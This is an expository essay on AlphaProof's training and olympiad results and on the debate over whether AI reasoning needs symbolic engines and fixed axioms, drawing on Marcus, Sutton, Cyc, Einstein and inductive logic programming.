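Many of the translations do not mean what the original problem meant. On a sample of olympiad problems, the translator was right 60% of the time. For training this matters less than one might expect. Suppose that the original problem is to prove x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive number x, and the translator leaves out the word "positive". The new statement is false, since x = −1 gives −2. But it is a perfectly good exercise, because AlphaProof can disprove it, and Lean can check the disproof without any reference to the original. A mistranslation that happens to be true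 is an exercise of the same kind. The program needs a large supply of statements that Lean can judge, and it makes no difference whether anyone meant to ask them. (A person who wants an answer to the original question does need a faithful translation.)

During reinforcement learning, a scheduling program chose a statement and picked at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it, so nobody had to know beforehand which statements were true. The scheduler gave the most weight to statements that AlphaProof had not yet tried often or that it solved only some of the time. Statements it had repeatedly failed on got a tenth of that weight, and statements it had proved 12 times in a row got a thousandth. The scheduler dropped a statement once AlphaProof had disproved it. The limit on simulations per attempt started at 250 and rose with each recent failure, up to 16,000.

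Of its own attempts, the network learned only from those that ended in a verified proof or disproof. Each one supplied state–tactic pairs, which trained the policy to suggest the tactics that had worked and the value function to predict how many steps remained. A tenth of the training data still came from Mathlib.

This stage took about 80,000 TPU days. By the end, only a fraction of the 80 million statements remained undecided, and AlphaProof needed much less search. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more simulations.

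### Training on one problem

If a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train further for that problem specifically, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Repeating attempts at the problem would not be enough, because the network learns only from successes and an unsolved problem provides none.

The program therefore starts by producing variants of the problem. A Gemini model writes most of them, guided by 791 examples of problems paired with variants. It may simplify the problem, generalise it, propose a lemma or guess at the steps of a proof. For the 2020 inequality, a variant might have two numbers in place of four, or leave out the condition on their order. Another program systematically changes the hypotheses and the goal. The process repeats from promising variants for up to 15 rounds and produces hundreds of thousands of statements for each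 problem.

AlphaProof then trains a copy of the general network on the original problem and its variants, using the same loop as before, until it proves the original or the budget runs out. As in the main training, the variants need not be true. The easier ones give the network successes to learn from, and the tactics that work on them may also work on the original.

Before DeepMind released the details, Lean users discussed the results in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a forum thread started by a member of the AlphaProof team. They wondered how the program could learn anything from a single problem, and several guessed that the variants made this possible. The benchmark results support this guess, although the comparison also involves a large difference in computing power.

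### Benchmark results

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had formalised in Lean. MiniF2F contains problems from school contests. Formal-imo contains 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding plane geometry. PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates, and the researchers reserved 189 of them for testing.

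| Method | Computing per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time learning | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time learning | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The strongest earlier system in DeepMind's comparison was DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese system from 2025, which solved 88.9% of miniF2F and 5.3% of the Putnam problems. HyperTree Proof Search had reached 41% on miniF2F. The miniF2F figures are not strictly comparable, because DeepMind had corrected faulty statements in its copy, some of them false. Such corrections cannot explain the gap on the Putnam problems, where AlphaProof solved more than five times as many as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with two minutes of computing.

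The later gains took far more compute. Raising the compute per problem from 2 TPU minutes to 12 TPU hours, a factor of 360, added about 10 percentage points on the olympiad problems. Raising it to 500 TPU days, another factor of 1,000, added about 15 more. At that setting, the 258 olympiad problems took about 129,000 TPU days, more than AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. These are the results on the olympiad problems:

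| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU days, with test-time learning | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU days, with test-time learning | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Combinatorics, which deals with counting, arrangements and games, started far behind and gained the least from extra computing, 9 points compared with 37 in number theory. On the Putnam problems, the weakest subjects at the largest budget were geometry, at 35%, and linear algebra, at 38.9%.

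One possible reason is that combinatorial problems are awkward to state in Lean. Gemini also translated them least accurately, getting a third of a small sample right compared with four-fifths in algebra. AlphaProof may therefore have practised on fewer statements that resemble real contest problems. Another possible reason is that Lean's automatic tactics help most with equations and inequalities. Hubert and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

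Past contest problems are also a less reliable test than a new contest. DeepMind removed translated problems that closely resembled a test problem, but the web text used in pretraining may have included discussions of old olympiad problems in ordinary language.

### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed all its settings before the organisers released the 2024 problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem, P4, because Mathlib lacked some basic notions of olympiad geometry, such as the inscribed circle, and many such problems could not be stated in it. For the other five, experts wrote the Lean statements by hand. The judges had told DeepMind that they were mainly interested in whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate them. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalised P1, P2 and P6,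 the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve.

Four of the five problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Lean needs a definite statement to prove. The experts left the answer blank. A Gemini model that could run Python programs proposed 500 answers to each of these problems, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to P1, 98% of those to P2 and 7% of those to P6.

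The difference comes from the problems. P1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. One example refutes the proposed answer "all integers", since α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

P6 concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). The task is to find the smallest number c such that, for any such f, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x refutes c = 1, because f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. Refuting c = 10 requires proving that nine values are always enough, which is already a large part of the problem.

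AlphaProof proved P1, P2 and P6 after two to three days of test-time learning on each, but did not solve the combinatorics problems, P3 and P5. AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4, so the combined system had four complete solutions at 7 points each, or 28 points out of 42. According to Google DeepMind, gold medals began at 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached that score. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who judged the solutions with Myers, said the program's ability to find a non-obvious construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

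The solutions are comparable to those of silver medallists, but the conditions are not, since contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, remarked in the Wieser thread that the students would also have solved far more problems in three days.

### What the solutions were like

The task in P2 is to find all pairs of positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all sufficiently large n. The only such pair is a = b = 1, and the key to the proof is the number m = ab + 1.

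Neither a nor b shares a factor with m, so by Euler's theorem there is a positive exponent k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1 when divided by m. If n is large and one less than a multiple of k, then a(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is zero, so m divides aⁿ + b. By symmetry m also divides bⁿ + a, so it divides the greatest common divisor of the two. Since that divisor is the same for all large n, m must also divide aⁿ + b when n is a large multiple of k. In that case aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, so ab + 1 divides b + 1, which is possible only if a = 1. By symmetry, b = 1.

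Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, a blogger's close reading of the contest solutions, finds that AlphaProof's proof follows nearly the same path as the neatest official solution. The Lean code is much stranger. It opens with a proof by induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, carries out the whole substantive argument in the base case, and then closes the induction step, whose goal is identical to its assumption. The reward of −1 per tactic discourages such detours but doesn't eliminate them, because the search stops at the first valid proof without simplifying it afterward.

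On P6, which only five contestants solved, AlphaProof's approach differed from the human solutions. A person would usually start by proving general properties of f, for example that it never takes the same value twice. As far as Lemmata could tell, AlphaProof proved nothing general about f and instead applied the defining condition repeatedly through a long list of cases. Lemmata concludes that the system can grind out long solutions but shows little sign of creative mathematics.

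That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from three solved problems, and the P2 proof does contain the idea that makes the problem easy. Still, a mathematician can learn from a case-by-case proof that the theorem is true without gaining much insight into why. The two unsolved problems also fit Lemmata's description. In P5, a snail has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns without knowing where the monsters are. It needs 3 attempts to guarantee success. People think naturally about strategies, but in Lean one has to define a strategy as a function from everything the snail has learned so far to its next path. DeepMind's experts failed to formalise the problem on the first day.

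The published proofs depend on particular versions of Lean and Mathlib. In November 2025, in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a reader reported that one of the Putnam proofs no longer ran, apparently because one of its tactics had since changed. It should still run in the version DeepMind used. Another reader asked why a chart in the paper marks P2 of 2024 as unsolved when the paper also prints AlphaProof's proof of it, and had received no reply by the end of February 2026. The contest and the benchmark were separate runs with different versions of the system, which may explain the discrepancy.

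Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that an advanced version of Gemini scored 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, enough for gold. It worked from the ordinary problem statements, within the contestants' time limit and without Lean. Formal provers are now also used outside contests, whose problems draw on a "known fixed library" of concepts, as Hubert and colleagues note. According to Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, an agent that writes Lean proofs settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents called AlphaProof Code had written more than three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptography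 of the messaging app Signal.

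## Two views on whether reasoning needs a separate symbolic engine

Days after DeepMind announced its silver-medal result in July 2024, Gary Marcus called the two provers "powerful proof of concept" for an idea he had defended since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He holds that neural networks are good at quick guesses from familiar examples, that explicit rules are good at exact inference, and that a reliable system needs both. A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal scores with general models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. This fit the opposing view that networks need hand-built rules only temporarily.

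### Why errors pile up

Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, compares a language model to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so is no help with 13 × 14. He grants that the models generalise a little beyond their examples, but says they multiply four-digit numbers much better than six-digit ones. They also make mistakes on old riddles with altered wording, such as one in which the mother is dead and ChatGPT still names her as the answer.

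In his account, the cause is that a language model only predicts the next word and has no built-in way to check the prediction. He concludes that we can either abandon such models or use them as components of larger systems that reason better, much as a child uses the times table in long multiplication. He counts AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof among these larger systems, because formal systems check what their networks propose.

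In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, gives a more specific reason to distrust networks with long arguments. A language model feeds each output back in as the next input, so its approximation errors compound. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, makes independent errors and never corrects them. It would then get a 10-step argument right 90% of the time, a 100-step argument 37% of the time, and a 247-step argument, as long as the longest proof in AlphaGeometry's training data, 8% of the time. A program that applies rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C" makes no such errors, however long the chain.

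He also argues that written rules reach further than the examples behind them. Suppose a network learns from pictures that if one tower is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third. Its training covered only so many towers. Once someone writes the pattern down for any X, Y and Z, it holds for any number of objects, and for digits as well as towers. (Rule P, about parallel lines, has the same form.)

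The compounding argument depends heavily on the model never correcting itself. If the model can reread its work and catch most of its mistakes, the 8% figure could be far too low. Applying a rule exactly also doesn't help if the rule is wrong. People wrote the rules for AlphaGeometry and Lean, but d'Avila Garcez wants to extract rules from trained networks, and such rules describe the network only approximately.

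### Belle and Marcus's six limits

*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this position. Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, and Marcus give three reasons why pure logic failed: hardly any application comes with a complete list of the relevant facts, few statements are true without exception, and images and sound contain far too much detail to write out as logical statements. They therefore want networks for perception and learning, but they also list six limits of using networks alone. The last column below, which is not from their paper, compares each limit with the two provers.

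| Limit | Belle and Marcus's point | AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning | Networks struggle to combine parts into larger wholes and to tell causes from correlations | The engine or Lean's tactics carry out much of the combining; causes do not arise |
| Data | Networks need large amounts, which many fields lack | Both needed huge amounts too, but programs generated them |
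| Expert knowledge | It is hard to add to a network | People can add a rule or a theorem directly |
| Explainability | Nobody can easily see how a network reached its answer | Anyone can inspect the proof, though not why the network chose a step |
| Guarantees | A network outputs probabilities and may break a constraint | Lean rejects invalid proofs; AlphaGeometry's guarantee is weaker |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Performance drops when the world differs from the training data | A bad suggestion wastes time without producing a false theorem, but the system may still fail |

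The provers do best at providing guarantees and using expert knowledge. They do less to reduce the need for data, and instead generate the data they need. Other hybrids need less data. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), first published in *Nature*, she says that a network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that her hybrid needs a tenth of that.

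Language models' weaknesses don't by themselves prove that reasoning needs a separate engine. Belle and Marcus argue that these models plausibly do well on tasks they saw in training and badly on slight variations, and that logical reasoning consists largely of handling such variations, for instance by substituting one symbol for another. They write that this suggests a solver "distinct from the LLM machinery is unavoidable".

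Even as a suggestion, "unavoidable" is a strong claim to base on a premise that they call only plausible. The studies they cite, from 2022 to 2025, show that particular models failed at particular tasks, and later models may not. To justify "unavoidable", they would have to show that no amount of training can teach a network to apply a rule reliably to unfamiliar symbols.

Elsewhere they more cautiously call neuro-symbolic AI "likely necessary for progress", because reliable answers about the world require an explicit model of it, but "not sufficient on its own". A network trained to respect a rule may break it afterwards, or may learn something other than what its designers intended. Chatbots with calculators and other tools still don't use them reliably. Some harms are hard to quantify, which makes them hard to state as formal constraints. Marcus had made a similar concession about the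 2024 provers. He wrote that they relied on "a kind of cheat", because people had translated the olympiad problems into formal language, and that a complete system would have to build its own models from text and video.

### The bitter lesson

The other side usually starts from Sutton's (2019) blog post *The Bitter Lesson*, which reviews 70 years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes the program.

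Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that researchers should build in only the methods for finding knowledge, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down. His first example is chess, where many researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game before a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton told *Nature* in 2025 that adding a more hand-crafted, symbolic element to today's AI is "probably a mistake".

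AlphaGeometry fits this pattern in one respect, since it solved more problems when a trained model replaced hand-written rules of thumb for adding points. The lesson's implications for the engine are less clear. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power, and AlphaProof uses both on a large scale. But his post doesn't settle whether Lean counts as built-in human knowledge. One could say that Lean's kernel resembles the rules of Go, which programmers also gave to AlphaZero, and that only Mathlib and the hand-written tactics resemble human strategy.

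Both sides cite search as support for their view. Scientific American's article offers Stockfish, the best chess program, as a counterexample to Sutton because it pairs a neural network with a "symbolic tree of allowable moves". But Sutton credits the victory over Kasparov to searching such a tree.

### Why OpenAI's team did without Lean

Noam Brown, one of the three core researchers on OpenAI's 2025 olympiad effort, had spent years on programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he said that with AI improving so fast, building a system for a single task no longer seemed the best use of time. The team wanted techniques that would carry over to other work, and Lean, though useful to mathematicians, "has its limitations".

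His colleague Alex Wei explained that they hoped to carry their work over to other tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning had mostly concentrated on tasks where a program can check the answer, as Lean does for AlphaProof. Informal proofs are hard to verify, and so are most of the things people want from AI. Wei thinks that "a lot more of the world can be approached with informal reasoning" than anyone can formalise. If he is right, a method that needs a checker can handle only a small part of what people want AI to do.

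The third member, Sheryl Hsu, said that on the hardest problem of the 2025 contest, their model used a great deal of computing and then replied that it had no answer instead of making one up. One such reply doesn't show that a model can check every step of a proof, but it is some evidence against Marcus's claim that language models are inherently unable to check their own work.

When the interviewer asked whether the result meant that informal reasoning at scale could match or surpass formal verification, Brown said he would not draw that conclusion. He said that narrow systems can far surpass general ones in some fields, and that a general model combined with a formal one may be better than either. So he and Marcus agree that the combination is useful but differ over whether a general reasoner needs it.

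DeepMind switched from AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad to a general Gemini model in 2025. Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean users' forum that Lean had been the only way to do well at the olympiad the year before, and that this was starting to change.

Some opponents of hybrids went much further than Brown. Marcus reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, compared adding symbols to a network with bolting a petrol engine onto an electric one. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected that one "can't make logical reasoning compatible with gradient-based learning". Gradient-based learning adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error. This requires an error that changes smoothly, but a proof step is either valid or invalid.

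AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof never train a network *through* a logic engine, so LeCun's objection to doing that, though a good one, doesn't apply to them. The engine or Lean produces correct examples, and the network then trains on them as ordinary text.

### What counts as neuro-symbolic

Marcus's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes symbolic AI very broadly, as a tradition that represents knowledge explicitly and uses classic programming languages, and adds that all of the world's software relies on it. By that standard, almost any product built around a language model is a hybrid of neural and symbolic AI.

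Marcus applied the standard in April 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after its source code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a 3,167-line part of the program that consists largely of if–then conditions, with 486 branch points. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling. His essay doesn't compare the product with and without that code, though, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the model.

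In a footnote, Belle and Marcus leave open whether attaching a Python interpreter counts in the same way as attaching a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. For d'Avila Garcez, a language model becomes neuro-symbolic when it writes a program and something executes that program. It isn't neuro-symbolic just because its inputs and outputs are symbols, or because its own code is in Python.

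Python and Lean differ in whether they check the model's inferences. Suppose we ask a model whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. It writes a Python program to test n from 0 to 30, gets a prime every time, and answers yes. Python did the arithmetic correctly, but the answer is wrong because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The network made the faulty inference from 31 cases to all of them, and Lean would not have accepted that inference as a proof.

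The widest use of the term came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in unfamiliar games the model wrote down the mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He called his assessment "VERY tentative" and said the key question of how robust the ability is remained open. The month before, he had suggested that Astra's advance might prove "merely incremental".

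An obvious objection is that "neuro-symbolic" now covers so much that nothing could refute the theory. If a network that writes rules in its notes is neuro-symbolic, then so is one that writes a proof in ordinary language, since the proof is also full of symbols and rules. Marcus could then count any success as support and attribute any failure to a lack of symbols. He answers that his position hasn't changed. He says he wrote in 2018 and 2022 that deep learning would need supplementing, and that code interpreters, tool use and the software around models are such supplements.

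That answer works for Claude Code and for Python, which are separate from the network. It works less well for Astra's notes. It helps to ask, for each kind of system, what actually applies the rules:

| Arrangement | What applies the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate engine or checker | A program with fixed rules of inference | AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof |
| Code the model writes | An interpreter, which runs the code whether or not it fits the problem | A chatbot with Python |
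| Written notes | The network, as it reads its own text | A model that keeps rules in shorthand |
| Rules learned in the weights | The network, with nothing written down | A model that answers directly |

Marcus has defended two claims, which this table separates. The first is that good reasoning uses explicit symbols and rules. Astra's notes are evidence for this claim and against the view that symbols are a mistake altogether. The second, which he and Belle put forward in their paper, is that something distinct from the language model must do the reasoning. If Astra's network applied its own rules, as the notes suggest, its success counts against the second claim. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works.

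Where the rules are stored also determines who can check them. Anyone can read AlphaGeometry's rules, and Sicca and colleagues found some missing. Written notes are readable too, but nothing forces the network to follow them. Rules in the weights can't be read unless someone extracts them, which d'Avila Garcez wants to do but calls "a daunting task, if not impossible" for networks as large as language models.

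## Two views of reasoning where no axioms are given

The argument about separate engines concerns what should apply the rules, and it depends on somebody already having them. Outside mathematics, people usually don't have such rules. For example, a judge with an unusual case or a biologist with a surprising measurement has no list of axioms from which the answer follows.

Sceptics conclude that we can learn little from AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof about reasoning without given axioms, since people had fixed the axioms before either program started. Optimists think the same division of labour can find the axioms. A network would propose them as hypotheses, a symbolic program would derive their predictions, and observations would replace the proof checker as the test.

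### What fixed axioms supply

AlphaProof could learn from its own attempts because Lean always checks proofs correctly, barring a bug in its kernel. Lean accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the definitions and three axioms. The first axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes related objects equal once a proof has grouped them together.

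Even a slightly less reliable checker would corrupt much of the training data. Suppose a prover makes 1,000 attempts, of which 10 are valid, and the checker accepts all the valid ones and 1% of the rest. It then accepts about 20 proofs, and about half of them are wrong. A network that trains on all 20 learns to produce more of the mistakes the checker misses.

Fixed axioms also make it possible to generate unlimited training data. AlphaGeometry's engine derived true theorems from random diagrams, and Lean could check proofs of any well-formed statement the translator produced, even one that didn't match the original problem. Medical training data could be made similarly by generating random patients and applying a list of rules about diseases. But those cases would only reflect the rules, so a network trained on millions of them would learn any mistakes in the rules.

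The vocabulary is settled too. In AlphaGeometry's small language, "midpoint" means the same thing in every problem. Before AlphaProof started, DeepMind's experts added what Mathlib lacked for olympiad problems, including about 100 elementary theorems. Ordinary language is much looser. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare the sentences "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but all Swedes share one king but not one mother. Anyone translating the sentences into logic has to know this already.

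Because every rule is sound, a long proof is as reliable as a short one. The last line of a 247-step proof in AlphaGeometry's training data is as certain as its premises. AlphaProof can therefore cite a Mathlib theorem without repeating its proof, however long.

New information also cannot overturn a theorem. When AlphaGeometry adds a point, its engine keeps every fact from the previous run, and once AlphaProof has proved one part of a goal, it never has to return to that part. Everyday conclusions are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them. If we hear that the president is flying into town tomorrow, we may plan a different route to work, and we change our plans again if the evening news reports a different destination. Lenat and Marcus point out that even the rule that everyone has a mother, who is a different and older person, must have exceptions, because otherwise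 there would already have been infinitely many people.

### Four ingredients and a fixed library

AlphaGeometry's and AlphaProof's developers describe these limits themselves. Trinh and colleagues list four ingredients that their method needs in a new field:

1. "an implementation of the domain's objects and definitions";
2. a sampler that produces random premises;
3. a symbolic engine that works with those definitions;
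4. a traceback procedure.

They expected difficulties even within mathematics. Formal definitions in combinatorics were still at an early stage in 2024, which made the first two ingredients hard to build, and a strong engine for any field requires deep expertise in it. They were still hopeful, because proofs in other branches of mathematics also depend on introducing a new object. To show the resemblance, they compared a proof of an inequality from the 1964 olympiad with a geometry proof, line by line.

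Each ingredient depends on somebody knowing the field's rules. Traceback, for instance, shows which premises a conclusion used, but not whether those premises are true. In geometry the sampler's premises are true by stipulation, so nobody has to check them.

Hubert and colleagues write that olympiad problems draw on a "known fixed library" of concepts. They see the next step as "theory building", or continually adding new concepts to that library, which research also requires. In solving the second problem of the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof found the useful number ab + 1, but the library already contained greatest common divisors, remainders and Euler's theorem. Building a theory would mean inventing an idea like the greatest common divisor. Lean can check that a new definition is well formed but not whether it is worth having, so even in mathematics its perfect checking covers only part of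 the work. Hubert and colleagues leave mathematical taste as an open research question, although they expect AlphaProof's successors to help in other sciences.

### Attempts to write the rules down

In 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By then, several start-ups were building systems to produce verified proofs, on the theory that a machine that masters mathematical reasoning can master intelligence. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski replies that Enlightenment thinkers had a similar hope for law and politics, and that it failed.

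His main example is the Prussian legal code. Frederick II wanted laws so clear that nobody could manipulate them through interpretation. The final version took effect in 1794, with more than 17,000 articles meant to cover every situation. But the code left technical terms undefined, so readers often had to consult the Roman law it was supposed to replace. It also failed to cover many situations. Judges could not rely on earlier decisions, so they had to interpret the code themselves.

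This is good evidence against writing down every legal rule in advance, but weaker evidence against learning rules from past decisions, because the ban on precedent kept judges from using those decisions.

Logical AI ran into similar trouble in the twentieth century. Belle and Marcus list three difficulties. Two of them would have been familiar to a Prussian judge, namely that the rules never cover everything and that few of them hold without exception. The third is perception. Any black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels can be described with 256 true-or-false statements, not the 2²⁵⁶ propositions that Belle and Marcus say it takes. But there are 2²⁵⁶ possible images, or about 10⁷⁷, and a logical definition of "picture of a horse" would have to classify all of them.

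Researchers tried to handle exceptions by attaching probabilities to logical statements. The resulting systems were at least as slow as pure logic, and their designers mostly did not address where the probabilities should come from.

The largest attempt to write down common sense was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. His staff looked through random texts for things that writers assume their readers know. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse that goes into a barn while "its" head is wet. We know the head is the horse's only because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would write this down, generalise it to "animals have heads", and add that an animal normally has just one. By 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements, written by hand over about 2,000 person-years.

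Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. About half a dozen deductions lead to the answer yes, using six rules, including that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when something makes them happy. Every deduction is valid, but the rules are true only by default, so Lenat and Marcus call the result "a strong argument" and not a theorem. If each rule held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 74% of the time.

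Speed was another problem, because Lenat wanted a logic that could express whatever people say in English, and reasoning in such a logic is extremely slow. Cyc's general theorem prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so around 2013 the team quietly turned it off. Cyc relied instead on special-purpose reasoners, such as one that balances chemical equations, and had more than 1,100 of them by 2023.

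Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that the system ever showed general intelligence. Cycorp, the company behind it, was secretive, which makes the project hard to judge from outside. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Liu on Lenat's unfulfilled expectation that Cyc would learn by reading and running its own experiments once it knew enough.

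Sceptics and optimists can both accept this history. For optimists, Cyc shows how much work it takes to write axioms by hand. Sceptics can answer that the project stalled at the point where the program was supposed to start finding axioms itself.

### Einstein's two geometries

Albert Einstein drew the underlying distinction in *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences in January 1921. He said of mathematical statements that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality" (Einstein, 1921). In purely axiomatic geometry, "point" and "straight line" have only the meaning the axioms give them. To learn anything about real objects, we have to add the claim that solid bodies can be arranged in the ways Euclid's geometry describes. Geometry then becomes a natural science, which Einstein calls "practical geometry", and we can find out only by experience whether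 it is Euclidean.

AlphaGeometry works entirely from axioms. Its algebra gives every line one direction, so the angles of a triangle must add up to 180°. But on the surface of the Earth, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270°. AlphaGeometry would still correctly derive 180° from its axioms.

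Einstein says that he could not have formulated the theory of relativity without this view of geometry. On a rotating disc, measuring rods laid around the edge contract in the direction of motion, while rods laid along the radius keep their length. Going round the edge therefore takes more rods than Euclid's geometry predicts. Physicists eventually replaced a system of axioms more than two thousand years old, and optimists hope to automate this kind of revision.

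Einstein's lecture also discusses the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view that experiments never test geometry alone, but only geometry together with the laws of physics. If surveyors using light beams find a triangle whose angles add up to more than 180°, they can give up Euclidean geometry or conclude that the light did not travel in straight lines. A failed prediction thus shows that something is wrong but not which assumption to change, whereas Lean reports which step of a proof failed. Einstein thought Poincaré was right in principle, but that physicists of the time still had to treat rods and clocks as if they were simple, reliable instruments.

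### Axioms as hypotheses

Since the early 1990s, researchers in inductive logic programming have worked on programs that find rules. Given background facts and positive and negative examples, such a program searches for logical rules that imply the positive examples but not the negative ones.

*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) starts with an example of four people. Alice and Bob are lego builders, and Claire and Dave are estate agents. Alice and Claire enjoy lego, and only Alice is happy. The rule "everyone who enjoys lego is happy" fails because Claire enjoys lego but is not happy, and "every lego builder is happy" fails because Bob is a lego builder but is not happy. The rule "every lego builder who enjoys lego is happy" fits all four people. Once an inductive logic programming system has this rule, it can apply it as AlphaGeometry's engine applies its own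 rules. If Erin is a lego builder who enjoys lego, the system can deduce that Erin is happy. The deduction is valid, but Erin may still be unhappy, in which case the system needs a new rule.

The method often needs very few examples. From three words and their last letters, such a program can learn that the last item of a list is its first item if nothing comes after it, and otherwise the last item of the rest of the list. These two rules work for lists of any length. But the program can find them only if someone has supplied the concepts of a list's first item, the rest of a list and an empty list. People must also restrict the kinds of rules it considers, because the search is otherwise infinite. Sceptics can fairly say that the method still depends partly on a fixed vocabulary.

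A program can also choose which observations to make. The Robot Scientist, which uses inductive logic programming to study yeast, proposes hypotheses, designs experiments to test them, physically runs the experiments, interprets the results and repeats the cycle. Cropper and Dumančić describe it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently. Lean can check a single proof more conclusively than any experiment can test a hypothesis, but a program that chooses its own experiments can at least look for ones that would distinguish between rival hypotheses.

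Kevin Ellis, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and others at MIT make the fullest case for theory induction. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong et al., 2020) treats learning as a search for a program that would produce the observations. The researchers argue that programs generalize beyond the examples, can often be identified from just a few, and can be read by people, and that a general programming language can in principle express any solution a computer could carry out. They say the idea had had limited impact because earlier systems needed a special hand-designed language for each field, and usually a hand-designed search method as well.

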